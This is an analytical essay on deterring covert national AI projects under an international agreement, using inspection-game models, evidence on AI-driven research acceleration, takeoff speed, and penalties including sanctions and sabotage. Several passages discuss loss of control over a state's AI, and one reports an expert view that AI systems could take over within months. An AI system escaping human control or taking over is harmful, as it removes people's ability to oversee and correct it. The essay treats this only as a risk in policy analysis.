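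A state may prefer to wait even when cheating immediately would benefit it. At 80% detection, an immediate violation is worth 2.9 on average, but waiting for the sign is worth 6.7, because the state avoids cheating when it would probably gain little. A clean record in the first years of an agreement is therefore weak evidence about how the state will behave once takeoff looks fast.

The calculation assumes that a late start does not reduce the state's gain, but a project that begins two years later has less time to build a lead. At 84.5% detection, waiting would still be worthwhile unless the delay removed more than three quarters of the gain. The state could also limit the loss by preparing legally in the meantime, for instance by training researchers and building power stations.

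### When both sides see the evidence

If the inspector sees the same sign at the same time as the state, the agreement can set a different detection probability for each case, so the state gains nothing by waiting. The inspector would aim for 84.5% at first, then raise it to 96.0% if AI systems take over most AI research, or lower it to 62.9% if two years pass without that happening.

This also takes less monitoring on average. A 96.0% chance of detection requires an average of 3.21 findings within the response window, and a 62.9% chance requires 0.99. Weighting these by the chances of the two cases gives an average of 1.37 after the first two years. A fixed 96.0% chance would require 3.21, and even the 84.5% that deters a state that never learns anything requires 1.86. The average is lower because the required number of findings, ln(1 + d/b), is a concave function of the gain. Compared with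 1.86, the inspector needs 1.35 more findings if the sign appears and 0.87 fewer if it does not, but the sign has only a 17% chance of appearing.

This saves only running costs, because the inspectorate must still be able to reach 96.0% when the sign appears. If it needs six months to hire staff and install sensors, the state could start cheating during that time. The parties would also have to agree in advance what counts as the sign, because a state that wanted to cheat would dispute the evidence to delay the extra inspections.

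The evidence might instead come from inside a laboratory, where the state's own researchers see it months before anyone else. The inspector then has to maintain 96.0% throughout or accept some risk of a violation. A rule requiring laboratories to share their results would let the inspector rely on the cheaper plan, if the laboratories obeyed it.

If only the inspector sees the sign, it can leave detection at 84.5%, because the state still thinks fast takeoff has a 10% chance. A sudden increase in inspections would reveal what the inspector has seen, and the detection level needed to deter the state would then rise to 96.0%. An increase to only 90% would therefore be worse than no increase.

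Political scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a state might secretly arm and shift the balance of power. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, if rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to complete an arsenal before its rivals find out, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such wars are, the more likely rivals are to launch them against a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

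Their rivals are unsure whether a state is arming, whereas the state in the example is unsure how much it would gain from cheating. The two kinds of uncertainty can reinforce each other. Evidence of fast takeoff strengthens a state's motive to cheat, and rivals who see the evidence know this, so they have more reason to suspect even an innocent state. An attack on an innocent state acts as a very harmful false alarm. Suppose that, after the sign appears, a complying state faces a 50% chance of an attack that does it a harm of 10, equal to the penalty for cheating. By the false alarm formula, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 96.0% to 98.0%, because compliance no longer keeps the state safe.

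Uncertainty about future power can make conflict less likely. Standard models of war assume that states can foresee shifts in power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep revising the estimates. Shifts in power still cause some wars in the revised model, but the standard models predict too many. Similarly, a government judging takeoff from ambiguous signs will seldom be certain that a decisive advantage is within reach. In the example, a state that has seen the sign but still has doubts complies if inspectors miss no more than 4% of violations, about twice the share they could miss if it were sure.

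## How far apart are the gains from covert AI work under slow and fast takeoff?

The running example uses invented gains of 5 for a slow takeoff and 500 for a fast one, and nobody has measured the real gains. An analyst can still break the gain into parts, examine the evidence on each, and calculate how much the deterrence threshold changes when one part changes.

### The parts of the gain

An undetected project might give the state a decisive lead, or the state might lose control of its own AI, or the project might do neither and leave the state somewhat ahead. The gain is therefore

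d = (chance of a decisive lead × value of that lead) − (chance of losing control × cost of losing control) + the value of any smaller lead

Losing control means people can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI, even if it acts in ways they did not intend. All values are relative to complying, so a state that already fears its rivals may gain more from a lead than one that feels safe.

In a slow takeoff, the last term makes up most of the gain. In a fast one, the first two terms matter most. The figure of 500 assumes that an undetected project is certain to reach a decisive lead and stay under control. If the state thought its project had only a 10% chance of doing both, and expected no gain otherwise, the fast gain would be 50. The average gain would then fall from 54.5 to 9.5, and the threshold from 84.5% to 48.7%. A state's doubts that its engineers will succeed can reduce the temptation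 to cheat as much as doubts that takeoff will be fast.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from a few American companies and from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, but they do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*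 (2026).

METR's time horizon trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear how much a model improves with each doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

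In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents had completed, unaided, about 46% of the real research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models).

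In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's figures to argue that forecasters rely too much on test tasks. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google observes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. These findings are a serious objection to inferring takeoff speed from time horizons on test tasks, because a covert project would have to do real research.

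A more direct approach is to measure whether progress has accelerated at a company that uses AI heavily. METR's staff did this at Anthropic over eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

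METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Foreign governments must therefore estimate the probability of fast takeoff, q, from much weaker evidence than Anthropic's staff have, and their estimates are likely to differ.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation:

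1. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speedup.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
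3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

By the same reasoning, a covert project with as much research labour as a leading company but a hundredth of its computing power for experiments would initially improve its algorithms at a tenth of the company's speed. It would probably have less labour too, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A fast takeoff at the leading companies would not guarantee one in a hidden data centre, although a state might start from models that others had already trained. How much computing power the state could hide depends on verification.

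### From faster research to takeoff

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has a model that forecasts when AI will automate its own development and how quickly progress will follow. The model originally used time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend, so an uplift of 2 would grow to 3 and then to 5 over equal periods.

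METR's findings at Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of rapid progress. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They roughly define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

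In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. In February, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that at that rate the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Even this slower takeoff would give rivals only about a year and a half to notice and respond. In 2014, Paul Christiano thought an abrupt change fairly unlikely, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

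Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is less sure. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. The second question depends on a feedback loop with three stages:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** METR's findings persuaded Davidson that this effect is much stronger than it had seemed.
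- **More labour increases the total research effort.** Progress has roughly doubled in speed although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. This rules out the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.
- **More effort produces better AI.** Here the findings made only a small difference, since some of the recent progress came from new methods that happened to work well.

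Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not keep accelerating progress. Even if it does not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

Small differences in the strength of the loop lead to very different takeoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI goes through five equal improvements and the first takes 6 months. If each improvement takes half as long as the one before, all five take about 12 months. If each takes four fifths as long, they take 20 months. If each takes a quarter longer, because good ideas become harder to find, they take 49 months. With a year of data from one company, a government could not distinguish these paths with much confidence, so it could reasonably hold almost any value of q not close to 0 or 1.

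### Would a lead be decisive?

A fast takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely, but the state's lead in AI also has to give it power over its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. The usual argument is that AI would automate most labour, vast numbers of AI systems would speed up science and industry, and the resulting economic superiority would then become military superiority.

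Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and identify two conditions it requires. First, military capability must increase suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or intervene before it went too far. Second, the leading state must be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, since a country that can threaten nuclear retaliation can still resist.

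Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough to dominate other states. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) They picture AI advancing through numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, the speed of takeoff determines how long a head start the leader needs. A lead of 15 levels requires a head start of 30 months if each level takes two months, but only 15 weeks if each takes a week.

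Others expect a lead to fade. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, armies depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which better software cannot quickly produce. Miles Brundage and a co-author, Werner, argue that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so catching up with the leader is easier than moving further ahead. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres where it runs. They do not consider any of these points conclusive, since AI might improve its own algorithms without such diminishing returns and might strengthen a company's defences against theft.

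These objections apply to an open race, and some are weaker if the leader works in secret. Rivals cannot copy, steal or bomb a project they have not found. If they do find it, their response is part of the penalty b, so subtracting it from d as well would count it twice. Rivals that obey the agreement are also not trying to catch up. Katzke and Futerman think a state is unlikely to pull ahead gradually, because the losers would see it coming and because advances spread across borders, but both reasons assume that the work is visible. If a slow takeoff lasts five years and a project stays hidden for three of them while everyone else respects a cap, the gain might be well above 5.

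Secrecy also limits the gain, because a state cannot sell hidden AI, spread it through its economy or rebuild its armed forces around it without revealing the project. This strengthens Ding and Dafoe's argument, because the state could begin the slow work of adopting the technology only once secrecy no longer mattered. A covert project therefore offers a large gain mainly if AI can give a state power almost immediately, for example by disabling an opponent's nuclear forces.

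### How formal models represent the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models this choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means giving less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

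If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates changes its expected payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

This amount corresponds to d in an inspection game, since it is the difference in payoff between cheating and complying when the other side complies. If it is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is negative, they are in a coordination game, where restraint is stable as long as each expects the other to hold back.

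Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is 10% and the danger c is 50. If being first is worth 500 more than being second, accelerating brings a gain of 0.4 × 500 − 50 = 150. With a penalty of 10, the deterrence threshold is then 150/160, or 94%. If being first is worth only 10 more, accelerating changes the payoff by 4 − 50 = −46, so deterrence requires no inspection. Diffusion raises B, and there is little reason to race if the second mover soon gets most of the benefits.

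The model probably understates the temptation to break a ban. It assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so a country that holds back still has an even chance of being first. Under an agreement that nobody builds AGI, complying would offer no such chance, and a country that cheated successfully would gain the full benefit of being first.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, each earns C per round if both hold back, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country must stick to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

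C − F > d × h/(1 − h)

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With d at 150 and h at 1%, holding back must pay about 1.5 more per round than accelerating alone. At 20%, it must pay 37.5 more. Restraint thus becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, even if the prize stays the same.

The gain from accelerating depends on the size of the prize and on how much a faster pace improves the odds of winning it. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have studied how a technology race is affected by its decisiveness and by what the rivals know about each other. In RAND's model, x can serve as a rough measure of decisiveness. If x is 45%, accelerating improves the odds by only 5 percentage points, so even a prize gap of 500 is worth just 0.05 × 500 = 25, which is less than the danger of 50.

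Katzke and Futerman believe that informed states would prefer mutual restraint, because a race could lead to war, loss of control or the collapse of their own political systems. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their example, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability t expects 10t from restraint and 2t + (1 − t) from racing, so it holds back if t is above one ninth.

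That threshold is low, but it depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman say their argument still holds if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. The structure of the game does stay the same, but the states need much more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 67% confident that the other will show restraint.

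| Model | Gain from racing while the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, which may be positive or negative |
| Supporters of racing, as described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own assessment | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 − 10 = −8 |

The numbers in the last three rows mainly indicate which outcome a state prefers, so their signs matter more than their sizes. If the gain is zero or negative, a state that trusts its rivals does not need to be deterred. Inspectors are still useful because they can give each side grounds for that trust. Trust matters because, as Abraham and colleagues show, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer the loss c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate as well, however great the danger.

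### The danger to the state that cheats

Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions for a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely and more harmful. An AI that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces would threaten its own creators if they lost control of it. Such an advantage would probably also require capability to improve extremely quickly, so methods of control that worked on earlier systems might fail, and researchers would have little time to develop new ones. It is therefore inconsistent to give fast takeoff a gain of 500 and ignore the risk of losing control.

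Suppose that winning is worth 500 in a fast takeoff and losing control costs the state 1,000. An undetected project ends in one or the other. With a 30% chance of losing control, the fast gain is

0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 50

This gain under fast takeoff is the same as for a state that thinks its project has only a 10% chance of success, so the threshold again falls from 84.5% to 48.7%.

| Chance of losing control in a fast takeoff | Fast gain | Average gain | Deterrence threshold |
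|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 54.5 | 84.5% |
| 10% | 350 | 39.5 | 79.8% |
| 20% | 200 | 24.5 | 71.0% |
| 30% | 50 | 9.5 | 48.7% |
| 40% | −100 | −5.5 | None needed |

At a 30% chance of losing control, the fast gain is 10 times the slow gain instead of 100 times. At 33% the two are equal, and above about 36% the state would comply even without inspections. A small risk does little to deter cheating, because most of the fall in the required detection rate comes after the risk passes 20%. Research that makes AI easier to control therefore also makes cheating more attractive. If better safeguards cut the risk from 30% to 10%, the required detection rate would rise from 48.7% to 79.8%.

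The state may also be able to stop before the most dangerous step. If it could stop there and keep an advantage worth 100, it would never have to accept a gain of only 50 from a fast takeoff. Its average gain would be 14.5 and its threshold 59%, even if continuing carried a 30% chance of losing control.

Complying may not be safe either. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. The state in the example might likewise face a 20% chance that, if it complies in a fast takeoff, a rival will cheat and win. If it would lose 1,000 in that case, its expected loss from complying is 200. If its own project would remove that risk, its fast gain rises from 50 to 250 and its threshold from 48.7% to 74.7%,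 which cancels most of the deterrent effect of the project's danger.

All these figures depend on what leaders believe about the danger, and leaders may discount it or trust their own safeguards too much. Experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control, so a government can find respectable support for an optimistic view. A secret project would also be cut off from outside critics. During the Manhattan Project, scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. The test went ahead after the project's own scientists correctly concluded that the danger was negligible, but almost nobody outside the project could have checked their reasoning.

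The governments least worried about losing control are the most likely to cheat, so the average estimate of that risk is a poor guide, as it is for beliefs about takeoff. If five governments have the payoffs in the table and put the chance of losing control at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the average gives a threshold of 48.7%. The two least worried governments would still cheat at that level, and deterring both would take 79.8%.

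## Can a penalty still deter if takeoff is fast?

In the running example, a state always loses 10 if inspectors find its covert AI work in time. This assumes that other governments will act on the finding and will still be able to hurt the state. Governments have often failed to act on violations they knew about, and in a fast takeoff they might be unable to act.

### Iklé's question

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", warning that even when detection is very likely, a government may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

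Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions could work, mainly on cautious violators, but would be hard for governments to sustain. The injured country may care more about its long-term plans than about punishing a past violation.

Military responses had a weakness too. If the injured country merely restores the balance that would have existed without the agreement, the violator risks very little. Iklé summed up the violator's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In an inspection game, this puts b close to zero and the threshold d/(b + d) close to 100%, unless the violator valued the agreement itself. To deter, the injured country must leave the violator worse off, for instance by outbuilding it. Iklé warned that this requires a "double sacrifice", since the injured country must spend more on defence and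 risk a sharper arms race.

If governments don't respond to a detected violation, the violator keeps its gain, just as if inspectors had missed it. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. The state in the example complies if this product exceeds 84.5%. If inspectors catch 95% of violations, the state must also believe that governments would respond at least 89% of the time. If it puts that chance at 80%, the product is only 76%, and it cheats.

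### What followed detection in past cases

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four well-documented violations, including a Soviet radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In the summer of 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

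Former Soviet officials say the government chose the site because building on permafrost further north would have been difficult and expensive. They say it knew the site violated the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar soon, but thought the Americans would treat the violation as a technicality. If the Soviet government already expected discovery, better monitoring could not have deterred it.

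The United States demanded for six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar but threatened few consequences. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements a prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union. In September 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West.

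A united response to violations can break down, as it did over Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors. Roberts recounts that the Council's permanent members supported the inspectors for several years, until some of them began to prioritize resuming oil trade. The United States and Britain took military action against Iraq in 1998, which Koch and colleagues consider counterproductive. The 2003 invasion ended the dispute over Iraq's weapons, but with enormous losses, and some of the apparent violations had not been real.

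After North Korea violated its nuclear commitments, China would not accept sanctions, and in 1994 the United States negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea was to give up its suspected weapons programme in exchange for other benefits. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci nevertheless credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders. The United States then moved from threats to inducements. By September 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

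Four cases are too few to show how often penalties work. Koch and colleagues chose only agreements that somebody had violated, and a state that complies out of fear leaves no violation to study. They concede that their sample may be skewed, but say that arms control agreements without any violations are rare. The Krasnoyarsk case refutes the idea that near-certain detection is always enough to deter cheating. The cases also suggest why responses fail. In three of the four, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it. The fourth, Krasnoyarsk, was also the only purely bilateral dispute and the only one that ended in peaceful compliance.

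Governments might show more resolve over AI. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible when they sign an agreement, but their resolve could fade over the decades it might have to last. Britain and France cared about disarming Germany when they signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but by 1927 they were tired of enforcing it.

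### How large the penalty must be

If cheating is detected with probability p, the penalty deters only if it exceeds d(1 − p)/p. For the invented gains in the running example, the minimum penalties are as follows.

| Detection probability | State sure of slow takeoff | State that gives fast takeoff a 10% chance | State sure of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 54.5 | 500 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 23 | 214 |
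| 90% | 0.6 | 6 | 56 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5 |

With a 90% chance of detection, the example's penalty of 10 is more than enough to deter a state that does not know how takeoff will go, but less than a fifth of what is needed to deter a state sure that takeoff will be fast. Deterring the second state requires a penalty about eleven times the gain from a successful violation in a slow takeoff. With a 70% chance of detection, the penalty must be over forty times that gain.

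In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) used public data and a game-theoretic model to study terrorists, who also have a great deal to gain from a violation. Fear that terrorists might ship a nuclear bomb to the United States had led to demands that inspectors check every container. The study found that inspectors would probably have to check every container unless the United States retaliated severely against the attacker.

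Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, objected that a government might announce retaliation and then not carry it out. They extended the game to three stages to include this choice and found that empty threats can be part of an equilibrium when a government loses little reputation by not retaliating. An inspectorate that checks fewer containers because it relies on such a threat may therefore deter nobody.

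The rule d(1 − p)/p also assumes that the response ends the violation and removes the whole gain. Some responses hurt the violator without stopping it. If a response removes only a share of the gain, a caught state keeps the rest, and the penalty must exceed

d × (1 − p × share removed)/p

| Share of the gain that the response removes | Penalty needed if fast takeoff has a 10% chance | Penalty needed if the state is sure of fast takeoff |
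|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 56 |
| 80% | 17 | 156 |
| 50% | 33 | 306 |
| 0% | 61 | 556 |

At 90% detection, a punishment that leaves the project running must be about ten times as harsh as one that comes with a complete shutdown.

### When fast takeoff removes the penalty

Suppose rivals can always halt a project they find in time, but in a fast takeoff they can no longer punish the state behind it. For instance, the project may already have produced cyberweapons that make retaliation too dangerous. A caught state then loses 10 in a slow takeoff and nothing in a fast one.

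For a state that gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, the average penalty falls from 10 to 9. Its expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p) × 54.5 − p × 9

which is zero at p = 54.5/63.5, or 85.8%. The threshold was 84.5% when the penalty was the same in both scenarios, so it has barely moved. The reason is that fast takeoff tempts this state through the size of the prize, while most of its fear of punishment comes from the 90% chance of slow takeoff.

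A state that is sure takeoff will be fast loses nothing if its attempt to cheat fails. Its expected payoff from cheating is 500 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of detection. This is above zero for any p below 100%, so the state would cheat even at 99.9% detection, where it would still expect to gain 0.5.

| Probability of fast takeoff (q) | Tolerable chance of a miss, penalty always 10 | Tolerable chance of a miss, no penalty in a fast takeoff |
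|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 47% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

The 47% is the probability that a state assigns to a fast takeoff after seeing AI systems take over most AI research two years after signature. To deter this state, inspectors can now miss at most 2.2% of violations, down from 4.0%. Losing the penalty in a fast takeoff therefore weakens deterrence only a little when governments sign an agreement, but much more once they begin to expect a fast takeoff.

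All these figures hold only if rivals can still halt the project after discovering it. If a state in a fast takeoff kept its gain of 500 even after discovery, certain detection would deter it only when it put the chance of fast takeoff below about 2%. At 10%, it would expect to gain 50 from fast takeoff and lose only 9 from slow takeoff.

### Sanctions and the loss of chips

Enforcement under the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. In a slow takeoff, sanctions could easily outweigh the benefit of a small lead. But sanctions alone do not stop a project, so the last row of the table on partial responses applies unless the violator gives in. They also do most of their damage over years, so they are a weak threat to a government that expects to dominate its rivals within months.

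How credible sanctions are depends on who broke the agreement. Together, the United States and China could put great pressure on almost any other country. If one of them cheated, the other would have to organise the response against a great power whose trade many members need. Experience with Iraq suggests that such a coalition would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders who fear a covert project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

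Penalties that target computing power could work faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences chips need to run, having chips switch off when they exceed a computing limit, and restricting trade with violators. Governments could prepare these measures in advance and apply them within days. But a state planning covert AI work would use chips without such controls if it could get them. The penalty would then fall on the state's declared data centres, and its severity would depend on how much the rest of the economy relied on AI.

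A ban on new chips may also be a weaker deterrent if takeoff is fast. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a powerful state could cut off the supply of the most advanced AI chips for months or even years, because that supply is easy to disrupt. In a slow takeoff, a state without new chips would soon lose any lead it had gained by cheating. In a fast takeoff, the chips it already had might be enough to keep that lead. A country that made its own advanced chips would have less to fear from a ban in either case.

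States could also put up the penalty before anyone cheats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores this idea for American pledges not to abuse an advantage in AI. Under one scheme, the United States would place valuable resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its pledge. Under another, important American assets would automatically be destroyed or locked if the United States launched a first strike.

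For covert AI work, a deposit would have an advantage over sanctions because a fast takeoff could not easily cancel it. A third party would already hold the assets, so rivals would not need the courage or strength to punish the violator. But to deter a state sure of fast takeoff at 90% detection, the deposit would have to be worth 56, and few governments would hand over so much. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers American consent to such schemes very unlikely today.

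### Sabotage and strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a more forceful deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its projects, covertly at first. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

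Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind an open race in which rivals can see large projects and threaten them in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that more stable versions of the scheme would include verification and enforcement. Parties to an AI agreement could therefore make the same threats against a hidden project once they found it.

A successful attack removes the violator's gain but may add little penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival destroys it, so it has little reason to halt first. Iklé's complaint about merely restoring the balance also applies, since b is then only the money and effort the state has wasted.

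Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it protects the project this way and ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn that it is hostile and can justify stronger measures. These benefits are real, but they come after deterrence has failed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement, doubts that sabotage would remove the gain from cheating. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), it notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can restore a saved version of their model, and attackers would struggle to reach chips spread over many sites. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI cites, players often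 sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed progress.

Whether a state is deterred depends largely on whether an attack would defeat its project or only delay it. If an attack removes only 80% of the gain, a state that gives fast takeoff a 10% chance would cheat even if detection were certain, because it would keep 10.9 on average and lose 10. MIRI concludes that sabotage would have to be backed by punishment, meaning attacks on targets unrelated to AI or even general war.

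War would be a penalty large enough to outweigh almost any gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals always halt a project they find and might also launch a wider attack that would mean a loss of 1,000 for the state. At 90% detection, a state sure of fast takeoff would comply if it thought the chance of attack was about 6% or more. A severe enough threat can therefore deter even if the state thinks it is unlikely to be carried out, as long as the state does not dismiss it entirely.

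Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the target of sabotage can make threats of its own. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and an American government that expected this could continue developing AI despite the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney also note that most people regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

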